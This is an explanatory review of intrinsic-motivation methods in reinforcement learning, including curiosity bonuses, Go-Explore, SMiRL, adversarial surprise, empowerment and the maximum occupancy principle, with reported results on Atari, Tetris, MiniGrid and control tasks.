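A novelty bonus is meant to shrink as the agent collects it, but this can also cause the agent to leave promising areas partly unexplored. For example, an agent at a fork between two long corridors might explore half of the left one, using up the bonus there, and then try the right one for a while. The unexplored half of the left corridor now lies beyond a stretch that no longer gives any reward, and the network may have forgotten how to get there. *First return, then explore* (2020) calls this detachment and hypothesizes that it has held back many exploration methods.

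The same paper describes a related problem, derailment, in which the agent's random exploratory actions stop it from getting back to a promising place. If 5 per cent of its steps go wrong at random and any wrong step is fatal, it completes a 100-step route back in about 0.6 per cent of its attempts (0.95¹⁰⁰).

*Go-Explore* (2019) describes an algorithm of the same name, designed to solve both problems. The algorithm keeps an archive of interestingly different states and a way to reach each one. It picks a state from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, explores from that point, and adds any new states it finds. Each stored state can serve as a stepping stone, an intermediate result from which the target becomes reachable.

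Go-Explore raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge to around 400,000 points, more than twenty times the best RND run, but the two figures aren't really comparable. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning Versus Evolution Strategies* (2021), the first phase of Go-Explore assumes that the agent can return to a stored state deterministically. RND's agent had to cope with randomly repeated actions from the start. Go-Explore deals with randomness in a second phase, where an agent learns to imitate the best solution in a randomised version of the game.

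*Never Give Up* (2020) keeps the bonus but makes it renewable. Its intrinsic reward is the product of two kinds of novelty:

r_intrinsic = novelty within this episode × novelty over the agent's lifetime

The agent measures novelty within an episode by comparing the current state with a memory of the states it has visited in that episode, and novelty over its lifetime with RND. It multiplies the two to get the bonus. Suppose a room's novelty within the episode is 0.8 on arrival and 0.1 a minute later, and the lifetime factor is 2 for a room the agent has hardly ever seen and 1 for a familiar one. Entering the rare room earns 1.6 and entering the familiar one earns 0.8, but after a minute in the familiar room the bonus falls to 0.1. In the next episode, entering the familiar room earns 0.8 again, so the agent is still rewarded for walking down a familiar corridor to reach the part it hasn't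 explored.

The agent also learns several policies that balance exploring and scoring differently. Its successor, Agent57, added a controller that chooses among them during training (*Agent57: Outperforming the Atari human benchmark*, 2020).

Agents have surpassed the scores that made Montezuma's Revenge a famous challenge, and beating the average human there no longer proves much. It's less clear how much of this progress came from curiosity bonuses, and whether they help in other games.

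### Every bonus in the same agent

Each of these papers combined its bonus with a different learning algorithm and amount of training. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2020) removed those differences in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They put four bonuses into the same agent, Rainbow, which combines several improvements to deep reinforcement learning, and trained it on each of 60 Atari games for 200 million frames. The bonuses were RND, curiosity with inverse-dynamics features, and pseudo-counts from two density models, the original CTS and the neural PixelCNN. Bellemare, who led the work on pseudo-counts, was one of the researchers.

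For comparison, they ran an agent without a bonus that simply took a random action 1 per cent of the time, after a more random start. They also tested NoisyNets, which explores by adding random noise to the network's weights. These are some of the average scores after 200 million frames:

| Game | Random actions | RND | CTS counts | PixelCNN counts | Curiosity | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
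| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −2 | −7 | −11 | −36 | −16 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
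| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 4,218 | 4,936 | 9,719 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 2,675 | 12,133 | 12,396 | 11,595 | 9,556 |

The bonuses made a huge difference on Montezuma's Revenge. But the newer RND was hardly better there than the pseudo-counts of 2016, although the original papers had reported much higher scores for RND. In the other five games with rare rewards shown here, no bonus was meaningfully better than occasional random actions, and on Gravitar all the bonuses were clearly worse.

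The last three games are easy to explore, and the bonuses often lowered scores in them. In Chopper Command, RND reduced the agent's score by almost four fifths. Across all 60 games, RND's final score was higher than the score of the agent with random actions in 25, lower in 34 and the same in one, although many of the gaps are small. NoisyNets, which uses no bonus, gave the most consistent improvements.

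Tuning may explain this, because Ali Taïga and colleagues had followed the usual practice of choosing the settings on Montezuma's Revenge. The best weight for the CTS bonus was 0.0005, a hundredth of what Bellemare and colleagues had used with their own agent. Ali Taïga and colleagues then retuned CTS and RND on five easier games. Scores rose on those games, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

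More training didn't help much either. The abstract says that none of the methods benefited from 1 billion frames instead of 200 million in the games with rare rewards, though the main text makes an exception for RND on Montezuma's Revenge. Elsewhere the scores levelled off or fell, perhaps because the bonus had collapsed. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) also lists this collapse as one of the serious drawbacks of RND, with the predictor eventually generalising so well that the bonus disappears. The longer runs used settings chosen for the shorter ones, and Ali Taïga and colleagues expect retuning to improve the results.

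### What the comparison refutes

The results are strong evidence against using Montezuma's Revenge as the measure of progress in exploration. A method could score much higher than earlier methods on that game because it had a better learning algorithm or more training, and the gain didn't carry over to other games.

Whether rewards are too rare to learn from depends partly on the learner. In Venture, the agent without a bonus in the RND paper scored 0, whereas Rainbow with occasional random actions scored 1,592. In Private Eye, the scores were 105 and 26,039. Ali Taïga and colleagues suspect that Rainbow's replay memory partly substitutes for a bonus. The memory stores past experience and replays the most instructive moments more often, so the agent can learn from a single lucky reward.

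Even so, the bonus produced a large gain in this comparison, raising the score from 780 to about 5,000 points with everything else in the agent unchanged. The comparison also isn't a fair test of RND as a complete method. An earlier workshop version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), acknowledges that its RND agent used only the bonus formula and left out other techniques that were critical to RND's original score.

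The comparison also covers only one agent, and it doesn't include Go-Explore or Never Give Up, which later did well in an agent with a world model. Because the goal was always to raise a game score, the results are weak evidence about how curiosity works as the whole objective. For example, an agent may explore very well in Chopper Command and lose points because of it.

### Weights that change during training

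A fixed weight on the curiosity bonus can help in one game and hurt in another, so two studies from 2026 let the weight change. Both used MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent has to find keys, open doors and reach a goal.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) used evolutionary algorithms to search for good reward schedules. The agent received the task reward plus three weighted signals: one for causing any change, one for novelty (the 1/√n bonus) and one for being close to the goal. The third isn't an intrinsic reward, since it requires knowing where the goal is. Each algorithm tested each of its schedules by training a new agent with it, and the best schedule then went through ten more training runs.

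On the harder task, the agent with the task reward alone averaged 0.668, where 1 would be an instant success and 0 is failure. The four evolved schedules averaged between 0.672 and 0.744. On the easier task, the best schedule averaged 0.902 against 0.871 for the task reward alone, but two of the others averaged only 0.266 because seven of each schedule's ten runs scored zero. With differences this small and only ten runs, the gains could easily be luck. The failures are more convincing. Keeping the three signals at equal weights throughout gave a score of zero on both tasks, so a badly weighted bonus can be much worse than none.

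*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) also varies the weight with the agent's situation. A small network chooses a weight for each state and learns to make the weighted bonus correlate with the task reward that follows. The bonus therefore grows in states from which exploring tends to lead to task reward, and shrinks elsewhere. Nguyen and Nguyen compared this method with five fixed weights between 0.1 and 2, using curiosity as the bonus. On four of five tasks, the adaptive agent learned faster early on and varied less from run to run. In two of these tasks they tracked the weights, which had mostly dropped to their minimum by the end of training.

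The adaptive agent may have done better because its bonus was smaller, rather than because the bonus was adaptive. Its bonus was also multiplied by 0.001, which made its largest possible weight 0.002. If the agents with fixed weights didn't get the same reduction, even the smallest fixed weight was 50 times as large.

The method had no clear advantage on the fifth task, a large empty room with a reward only at the goal. The agent most needs help exploring before it first reaches the goal, but during that period there is no task reward for the bonus to correlate with, so the weight stays close to its initial value.

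## Avoiding surprise in unstable worlds

The curiosity and novelty bonuses described so far reward an agent for encountering something unfamiliar. *SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning; Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) instead rewarded agents for staying in familiar situations. The idea comes from biology, since living things survive partly by keeping their surroundings predictable, for instance by building houses to keep out the weather.

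### Reward for a familiar situation

At every step, a simple model estimates how likely the current state s is, given the states the agent has met since the episode began. The reward is the logarithm of that probability:

r = ln p(s)

If a square on a Tetris board has been empty in 90 per cent of the frames so far, it adds ln 0.9, or about −0.11, to the reward when it is still empty, and ln 0.1, or about −2.3, when a block fills it. The model treats the squares as independent, so the reward for the board is the sum over all squares. Berseth and colleagues used a 4 × 10 board. If all 40 squares have been empty 90 per cent of the time, the reward is about −4.2 for an empty board and about −15.2 for a board with five filled squares.

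The model learns from each new state and resets at the start of each episode. Because it keeps learning, an agent can also gain by changing which states are familiar. A new shelter is surprising at first, but it becomes the most familiar place once the agent has stayed there for a while.

This reward makes an agent act when its environment becomes disordered on its own. In Tetris, new pieces keep falling, and carelessly placed pieces pile up in ever new patterns. The agent can keep the board looking the same only by clearing rows, whereas a novelty-seeking agent gets new patterns without learning to play.

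Berseth and colleagues call such worlds unstable, and they measure instability by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visit. In Tetris, the estimated entropy was 17.1 for a random agent, 18.6 for an agent trained with RND to seek novelty, and 5.2 for one trained with SMiRL to avoid surprise. RND had the larger effect in the Atari game Berzerk, where it raised entropy by 17.2 above the random agent's, while SMiRL lowered it by only 2.9.

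### Tetris, fireballs and falling robots

The agents in the main experiments received no task reward, except for those trained on it for comparison. In Tetris, SMiRL learned to play almost perfectly without dying, about as well as an agent trained on a penalty for dying. The agents with RND or prediction-error curiosity built increasingly varied patterns instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse over time. In two Doom scenarios where enemies throw fireballs, SMiRL learned to dodge them, while the novelty-seeking agents again got worse. These results are averages over six training runs.

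Berseth and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot twelve times on each task. When it started sliding towards a cliff at 1 metre per second, it learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. On a pedestal, it learned to stay up while random forces pushed it and boxes flew at it. On a treadmill, it learned to jump forward, which kept it on longer, but it didn't develop a good walking gait until the researchers added a novelty bonus. Novelty-seeking robots jumped off the cliff and the pedestal, presumably because there are many different ways to fall.

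It's impressive that the reward isn't defined in terms of rows, fireballs or falling. But the appendix describes two important changes to the games. In Doom, the agent learned to die as soon as possible because each new game returned it to a similar opening, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agent quickly stacked its pieces into a single tower to end the game, so they made the board reset without ending the episode.

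This agent sought death because the opening screens that follow are predictable, which is the same reason curious agents avoid it. It also had an incentive to end games early, because ln p is never positive on a Tetris board, so each further step lowers the total reward. SMiRL learned to clear rows only after its designers had removed dying as an easier way to avoid surprise.

Berseth and colleagues also added SMiRL's reward to the task reward. This sped up learning considerably in the humanoid walking task and the harder of the two Doom scenarios, and the agents fell or died less often. The researchers expected such gains in tasks that also penalize unpredictable events, such as falls during walking.

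### The dark room

In a stable world, an agent whose goal is to avoid surprise can achieve it by doing nothing. Critics first raised this problem, known as the dark-room objection, against the free-energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that living things act to minimise surprise in the long run. They ask why, if the theory is true, people don't find a dark, unchanging room and stay there.

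One reply is that surprise depends on what an agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states from the surprise of those states under the agent's own model, which includes evolved expectations. A person expects food and water, so a long stay in a dark room would be very surprising. A bat might expect to be there, as *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, describe this kind of reply as an appeal to optimism, because the agent predicts a full belly and then has to eat to make the prediction come true. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, reply instead that minimising prediction error over the long term requires curious actions, which lead the agent out of the dark room.

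The appeal to built-in expectations may work for brains, but it doesn't help SMiRL in a maze, because SMiRL's model starts each episode without any expectations. An engineer can supply some. When Berseth and colleagues started the model with a picture of a checkerboard-patterned Tetris board, the agent built something similar. But the engineer is then specifying the task through a picture instead of a score. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, acknowledges that built-in preferences work in practice much like a hand-written reward.

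Berseth and colleagues accept that their agent may find trivial solutions in static worlds. They answer that the goal is meant for realistic environments, which are full of weather, accidents and other agents. That's a reasonable defence of SMiRL, but it means giving up the claim that one goal suits every environment, so somebody has to know beforehand which kind of world the agent will face.

An agent in an unstable world may still need to explore to find the calmest place. In a game where enemies chase the agent through a house, an agent trained with SMiRL alone never reached the safe room. With an added bonus for reaching rarely visited places, it learned to search for the doors, whose positions changed every time. Searching brought more surprise early on but led to much less later. The two rewards can work together because the bonus measures novelty against all of training, while SMiRL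 measures surprise within one episode.

### Two players in one body

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) turns the two goals into a game in which two policies take turns controlling the same agent, each for a fixed number of steps. The Control policy's reward is ln p of what it observes, much like SMiRL's. The Explore policy's reward is the negative of Control's total, so Explore does well if it leaves the agent somewhere that Control can't make predictable.

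The game is also meant to solve the noisy-TV problem. If every observation reveals which place it came from, then

entropy of observations = average noise in the places visited + entropy of the places visited

An agent that maximises the left-hand side can do so by watching noise. In Fickinger and colleagues' analysis, it ends up spending time in each place in proportion to eʰ, where h is the noise there in nats. It would spend about 20 times as long in a room with 3 nats of flashing lights as in a dark one. But if Control can always get to a dark room by the end of its turn, Explore gains nothing from the noise and can only win by varying where it takes the agent.

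They prove a version of this. If there is a dark room exactly T steps from every state, where T is the length of Control's turn, the game takes the agent to within T steps of every state. The guarantee therefore depends on dark rooms, which make SMiRL passive. It is weak when the turn is long and the maze is small, because a single well-placed state could be within T steps of every other state.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. In a grid world with four rooms, some empty and some with flashing lights, the agent visited every room during training, and it visited more rooms per episode than agents trained with RND or SMiRL. The RND agent was drawn to the lights, and the SMiRL agent stayed in the empty rooms. In a related world, Control learned to go to a dark room, Explore learned to go back to the noise, and Control then learned to lock the door. Agents were also trained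 on four Atari games without access to the score, and the method scored highest in three of them.

This is good evidence that an agent with both drives copes with more kinds of world than an agent with one. However, Fickinger and colleagues set the two turn lengths separately to suit the environment. Because a person still has to choose how much the agent explores and how much it controls, the method isn't quite a single goal for all worlds.

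In *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) train one part of a policy to maximise surprise and another to minimise it, without making the two compete. They report better results on the URLB tests of pretraining than earlier methods that only maximised surprise. This supports learning both kinds of behaviour before the task is known, but it isn't evidence for a single goal that suits both stable and unstable worlds.

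### Choosing a direction from feedback

These two methods alternate between seeking and avoiding surprise on a fixed schedule. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options pays best, decides whether the reward will be ln p or −ln p. After the episode it receives this feedback:

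f = |H_agent − H_random| / H_random

H_agent is the entropy of the states in the episode, and H_random is the same entropy for an agent acting at random. The random agent can't respond to what it sees, so a large difference in either direction suggests control. The Tetris figures above would give 0.70 for avoiding surprise (|5.2 − 17.1|/17.1) and 0.09 for seeking novelty (|18.6 − 17.1|/17.1), so the bandit would settle on avoiding surprise.

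In Tetris, the agent chose to avoid surprise and consistently survived to the end of the 200-step games. In a maze, it settled on seeking surprise and found the goal, while an agent that always avoided surprise stood still. Hugessen and colleagues also built a game in which the agent can catch butterflies that fly about at random, and catching them makes the world more predictable. On a 32 × 32 map, the agent chose to avoid surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies without being given the score.

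On a 10 × 10 map, the bandit wrongly settled on seeking surprise, so the agent learned to keep away from butterflies. A random agent already caught most of the butterflies there, and seeking and avoiding surprise changed the entropy by about the same amount. The same thing happened on the large map when it was crowded with butterflies. The feedback rewards behaving differently from a random agent, and when random behaviour already works well, the easiest way to differ may be to do worse.

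In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the adaptive agent played Freeway and Breakout about as well as an agent trained on the score. But in Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, agents trained on the score experienced about as much entropy as random agents, so neither raising nor lowering entropy leads towards playing well.

Whether seeking or avoiding surprise works better may not depend on the game alone. In tests by Fickinger and colleagues, SMiRL did best on Freeway, because avoiding the cars keeps the screen predictable. But Hugessen and colleagues' surprise-avoiding agent scored zero on the Atari version of the game they used. The two teams used different learning algorithms, and possibly different models of which screens are likely.

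The adaptive agent uses the same rule in every environment. With this rule, it is fairly good at finding what it can control, but whether that is worth controlling depends on the environment.

### One reward for both kinds of world

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, propose a reward, called PRIME, that needs no switching. They derive it from expected free energy, a score that agents in Friston's framework use to compare plans. In plain terms, a plan scores well if the agent expects it to lead to outcomes it prefers or to teach it something:

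expected free energy = −(expected log-probability of the outcomes under the agent's preferences) − (expected information gain)

The agent prefers the plan with the lowest expected free energy. Suppose one plan leads to an outcome with a probability of 0.9 under the agent's preferences and teaches it nothing. Its expected free energy is 0.11 nats. Another plan leads to an outcome with a probability of 0.5, which adds 0.69 nats, but it also reveals which of two equally likely maps is right, which subtracts 0.69 nats. Its expected free energy is 0, so the agent first finds out which map is right.

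Furutanpey and Dustdar remove the preferences, keep the information gain about how the world works and add a penalty for randomness that no amount of learning can remove:

value of an action = information gain − λ × remaining randomness

The penalty is their own addition. With λ = 0.5, the untested switch from before is worth 1 bit on the first try and 0 after that, while each flip of the fair coin is worth −0.5. The agent should therefore explore while there is something to learn and avoid noise afterwards, without anyone choosing a direction.

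They tested it on a 10 × 10 maze and a 10 × 10 map with six butterflies, with the same settings for both and 15 training runs each. The maze figures are the best success rate over any 20 consecutive episodes:

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| Disagreement between models | 1.72 | 100% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
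| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

SMiRL failed in the maze and disagreement failed with the butterflies, as the argument implies they would. RND, however, did well in both. It caught slightly fewer butterflies than PRIME but was more reliable in the maze, so these two worlds don't show that a new reward is necessary.

PRIME's measure of information gain is in practice a visit count that depends on the agent's position, its action and the number of butterflies still alive. Each catch changes that number, which can make familiar squares count as new again. Furutanpey and Dustdar acknowledge that this is the main source of novelty in the game. Seeking novelty therefore led the agent to catch butterflies partly because the designer had included the number of butterflies in the count.

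The success in the maze didn't last either. By the end of training PRIME reached the goal in only 4 per cent of episodes, and the other agents without a task reward declined too. Furutanpey and Dustdar expect this, because an agent with nothing left to learn has no reason to go back to the goal. They suggest saving the policy at its peak for later tasks, but they used the task score to identify that peak.

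The experiments don't test noise avoidance, which is supposed to replace SMiRL's goal once learning is over. Furutanpey and Dustdar explain that captured butterflies don't come back, so the source of randomness runs out, and they leave a test with permanent noise for later work. However, on average two or three of the six butterflies were still flying at the end of an episode.

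## Keeping options open through empowerment and path occupancy

Empowerment and the maximum occupancy principle are intrinsic goals that depend on what an agent could do next, whereas rewards for surprise or novelty depend on what it has already seen. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its later observations. The maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for behaving in as many different ways as it can over the long run. Both assign a higher value to an open field than to a dead end, even if the agent knows the two places equally well.

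### Counting outcomes

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, using the idea of channel capacity from communication theory. The capacity of a telephone line is the most information that anyone could send through it. Empowerment treats the agent's actions as the message sent and its later observation as the message received:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current situation, A is the next action or sequence of actions, and S′ is the observation that follows. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could assign probabilities to its actions.

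On a grid where an agent can move up, down, left or right, an open cell offers four distinguishable outcomes, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the agent in place, so there are only three distinguishable outcomes and empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If every action has the same effect, empowerment is zero.

Maximising over the action probabilities makes a difference even in the corner. An agent that tries all four moves equally often stays put half the time, and the mutual information is only 1.5 bits. It reaches the maximum of 1.58 bits by bumping into the walls less often. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives a more extreme example, with 100 actions of which 99 lead to the same place. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is less than 0.06 nats, as if the agent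 had almost no choice. The maximum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the correct value for two real options.

Looking one step ahead usually isn't enough, so researchers compute empowerment over sequences of several actions. Jung and colleagues did this for a taxi that carries a passenger around a 5 × 5 grid, looking three steps ahead. In the situations they plotted, empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, or about 5 to 16 distinct outcomes. It was generally higher in the centre than in the corners. It also rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, near the destination, because being able to pick up or drop off the passenger gave the taxi more things to do.

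A taxi has to visit these places to do its job, although the calculation includes no reward for deliveries. The environment's design helps a little, since a successful delivery puts the taxi back in the centre. But the look-ahead limits the effect. A passenger three steps away makes no difference, because the taxi would need a fourth action to pick them up.

Adding up the influence of single steps can also miss influence that steps have only in combination. Belikov describes an environment where the agent presses 0 or 1 twice and then sees whether the two presses differed. If both presses are random, neither press alone carries any information about the result, but together they carry 1 bit, which fully determines it.

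### A property of places, not of agents

Empowerment is a property of a situation that depends on which actions are available and what effects they would have, regardless of which ones the agent takes. "Maximising empowerment" can therefore mean two different things, as Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) explain in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*. An agent can choose its actions so that the next observation gives a lot of information about them, or it can go to places where it would have many options.

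In the corner, an agent can earn 1.58 bits per step by varying its moves in the right proportions. An agent that seeks places with high empowerment would leave the corner, but once it reaches a good position, it doesn't have to use any of its options. Jung and colleagues compare this to a goalkeeper before a penalty, who waits in the middle of the goal because he can reach either side from there.

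### A reward that a network can learn

The standard way to compute empowerment starts with equal probabilities for all action sequences. It then raises the probability of sequences with distinctive outcomes, and repeats this until the result stops changing much. This requires a model that predicts the outcome of every sequence. With five actions, there are 125 sequences of three steps and almost 10 million of ten steps, and the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences.

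A cheaper method reverses the question and asks how much the next observation reveals about the action:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The agent can compute π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in situation s, directly from its policy. It has to estimate p(a | s, s′), the probability of the action given the situations before and after it, and can do so by training an inverse dynamics model q. This is the same kind of network that supplied some of the features for curiosity.

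Using q instead of p lowers the estimate by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much two distributions differ. This divergence is never negative, so the agent can only underestimate its influence, on average:

E(s) ≥ I(A; S′ | s) ≥ average of [log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)]

The expression in square brackets is the reward for a single step. In an open cell, with four equally likely moves and a perfect inverse model, it is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. In the corner, the reward for a successful move is also 2 bits. After a blocked move, the agent could have hit either wall, so the model assigns each possibility a probability of ½ and the reward is 1 bit. The average is 1.5 bits, as before.

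If the model can't recognise any of the moves, it gives each one a probability of ¼ and the reward is zero, even when the agent is in the open. This is a problem with camera images, where an action may change only a few pixels among thousands. A low reward can then mean either that the agent has little control or that the model is poor at recognising the agent's actions.

Continuous actions cause the opposite problem. If an agent can turn a dial to any position and read the result perfectly, the number of distinguishable outcomes is infinite, and so is its empowerment. Belikov suggests limiting the range of the actions and adding noise, but the agent's empowerment then depends partly on how much noise is added. A dial with 20 distinguishable positions gives 4.3 bits, and one with 2,000 gives 11.

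### Balancing without a task

Jung and colleagues tested empowerment on three simulated control problems. At each step, their agent calculated where each action would lead and how much empowerment it would have there, then took the action with the highest empowerment. It had a model of the physics but no task reward.

In one of the problems, a pole hangs from a motor that is too weak to lift it in a single turn. The agent looked only three steps ahead, but it swung the pole back and forth until it was upright and kept it there. Its movements were nearly the same as those of a controller that optimised an explicit reward for getting the pole upright quickly. In another problem, the agent kept a bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions, and many of its falls were physically impossible to prevent.

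The bicycle stayed up because falling over would have reduced empowerment to zero, since nothing the rider does after a fall makes any difference. The simulated physics is also smooth, so empowerment tends to rise gradually towards the best position, and an agent that looks only a short way ahead can still find the right direction.

The third result is less impressive than it looks. The acrobot is a two-part gymnast that hangs from a bar and can apply force only at the hips. The agent swung it up into a handstand and held it there, but its two basic actions, full force in either direction, weren't enough for balancing, so Jung and colleagues added a "balance" action designed for the handstand position. This action works only close to the handstand, so the agent still had to swing the gymnast up without help.

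The formula was the same in all three problems, but they also had to choose how far ahead the agent looks and how much noise to add, by trial and error for each problem. With too little noise, every outcome counts as distinct and all situations look equally good, while too much noise blurs together the effects of different actions.

Jung and colleagues think the method worked because these are all survival problems, in which the agent has to stay out of states where it can't do anything. If the task were to hold the pole at some arbitrary angle, empowerment would be no use. In a maze with an unknown goal, it would take the agent roughly to the place with the shortest average distance to all possible goals, which is a sensible place to wait until the agent learns where the goal is.

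### Whether empowerment leads to exploration

An agent that already knows the physics has nothing to explore, so Jung and colleagues repeated the pole experiment with an agent that had to learn the physics as it went. It reached its final level of performance after 3 episodes. They compared it with RMAX, an established algorithm that had a task reward and treated every unvisited part of its map as attractive. RMAX needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the map, but performed somewhat better in the end.

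This comparison is weaker evidence about empowerment than it seems, because the empowerment agent used a smooth model that generalises from a few examples, while RMAX had to visit each square of its grid. The empowerment agent's exploration also came from a separate rule, which raised an action's score, up to the highest possible empowerment, when the model's prediction of the result was uncertain. The agent used empowerment mainly to identify regions that weren't worth exploring.

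Researchers have disagreed about whether empowerment can drive exploration by itself. Some argued that seeking control isn't the same as seeking information, so the agent has no reason to improve its model. Others replied that an agent can't control its observations without an accurate model of them. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) tested this in small grid worlds that give a reward only at the end.

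Their agent had two prediction networks, one of which knew the agent's latest action and one of which didn't. The bonus was the difference between their errors, which is large when the action matters. They compared it with a curiosity bonus for observations that a network found hard to compress. The table gives the average number of steps, in millions, that agents needed to reach a full score:

| Task | No bonus | Curiosity bonus | Empowerment bonus |
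|---|---|---|---|
| Find the goal in the third of three rooms | 6.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Find a key, unlock a door and reach the goal | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Get a key from one side of a corridor and a ball from the other | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Each average covers ten runs, and a run that never succeeded counts as 10 million steps. In the three rooms, both bonuses clearly helped. On the second task, the empowerment bonus made almost no difference. It did best on the third, but the evidence that it beat no bonus is weak, because Massari and colleagues chose which direction of difference to test for after looking at the learning curves. Without that choice, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant.

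An empowerment bonus can help an agent find a rare reward. Leibfried and colleagues also combined empowerment with a task reward in simulated robots, and report better performance early in training and competitive results at the end. They had expected empowerment to help most at the start, while the policy is still poor.

### Getting stuck on a toy

An agent driven only by empowerment has no reason to look for more options once it has found enough. A familiar light switch gives it as much control as a new one, so the switch stays just as rewarding. Curiosity mostly avoids this problem because it fades once the agent knows what the switch does.

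Belikov expects such an agent to get hooked on any object with many settings, as people do on computer games. An agent with a notebook could write random letters in it forever. With 26 letters to choose from, each one earns log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, more than twice the reward for a step in the open grid. Adding other agents doesn't necessarily prevent this, because two agents can earn a high reward by exchanging meaningless messages as long as the replies are predictable.

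A noisy television is less of a trap for an agent that maximises empowerment than for a curious one. If pressing a button switches to a random channel, the picture shows only whether the agent pressed it, so the button gives at most 1 bit of empowerment, however many channels there are. But a remote control with a separate button for each of 100 channels gives 6.6 bits.

Belikov doubts that any change to the agent can solve this, and suggests changing its world. Every action would use energy, and the agent's movements would become unreliable when its energy ran low. Its empowerment would then fall, so it would have a reason to leave its toy and look for food. This is still a plan for an experiment, and somebody would have to design the right environment instead of the right reward.

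### Occupying future paths

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose a goal that requires the agent to use its options. They call it the maximum occupancy principle. At each step the agent receives

r = −ln π(a | s) − β ln p(s′ | s, a)

The first term is high when the agent does something it rarely does in that situation. The second, weighted by β, is high when the action has an unlikely result. On average, these terms equal the entropy of the agent's actions and the entropy of their results. The agent maximises the discounted total over its whole future.

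In many of the simulations β is zero, so only the variety of actions counts. Suppose an agent can always choose freely among four actions and its discount factor is 0.9. It does best to choose each with equal probability, which gives a reward of ln 4, or about 1.39, at every step. Its total discounted reward is then ln 4/(1 − 0.9), or about 13.9. A dead agent has only one action, staying dead, which it takes with probability 1, so its reward is ln 1 = 0 at every step.

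The agent therefore avoids death without any penalty for dying. How careful it is depends on the discount factor, γ. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(γV), where V is the value of the situation the action leads to. Suppose one of four moves goes over a cliff and the others lead to ground that is safe forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, each safe move has a weight of e^(0.9 × 13.86), or 262,144, and the fatal move has a weight of e⁰ = 1, so the agent steps over the edge about once in 786,000 tries. With a discount factor of 0.5, each safe move has a weight of only 4, and the agent steps over the edge once in 13 tries.

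According to Moreno-Bote and colleagues, this differs from punishing the agent for dying. An infinite penalty for death would make the agent stay as far from the edge as possible and always do the same thing, whereas the occupancy agent varies its behaviour as much as it safely can.

But the survival instinct depends on the programmer's choice to leave a dead agent no action except staying, which makes death worth nothing. If a dead agent could still choose among four commands that did nothing, the formula with β = 0 would value death at 13.9 as well. Empowerment doesn't need this rule, because commands with no effect are worth zero bits.

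### Food, dancing and an argument for entropy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put their occupancy agent in a house with four rooms and a small source of food in a corner of each. Every step used one unit of energy, a visit to the food restored ten, and the agent could store up to 100. They compared it with an agent that moved at random and with one that was rewarded for eating. The food-seeking agent also made some random moves, just enough that it survived as long as the occupancy agent.

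The occupancy agent quickly covered the available space in runs of 50,000 steps. Nobody had rewarded it for eating or for visiting rooms, so this is a better result than varied movement alone. It ate because an agent without energy can't move. Kiefer similarly explains that such agents appear to have goals because planning for long-term variety keeps them from acting as randomly as possible at every moment. When energy is low, walking straight to the food reduces variety now but allows much more of it later.

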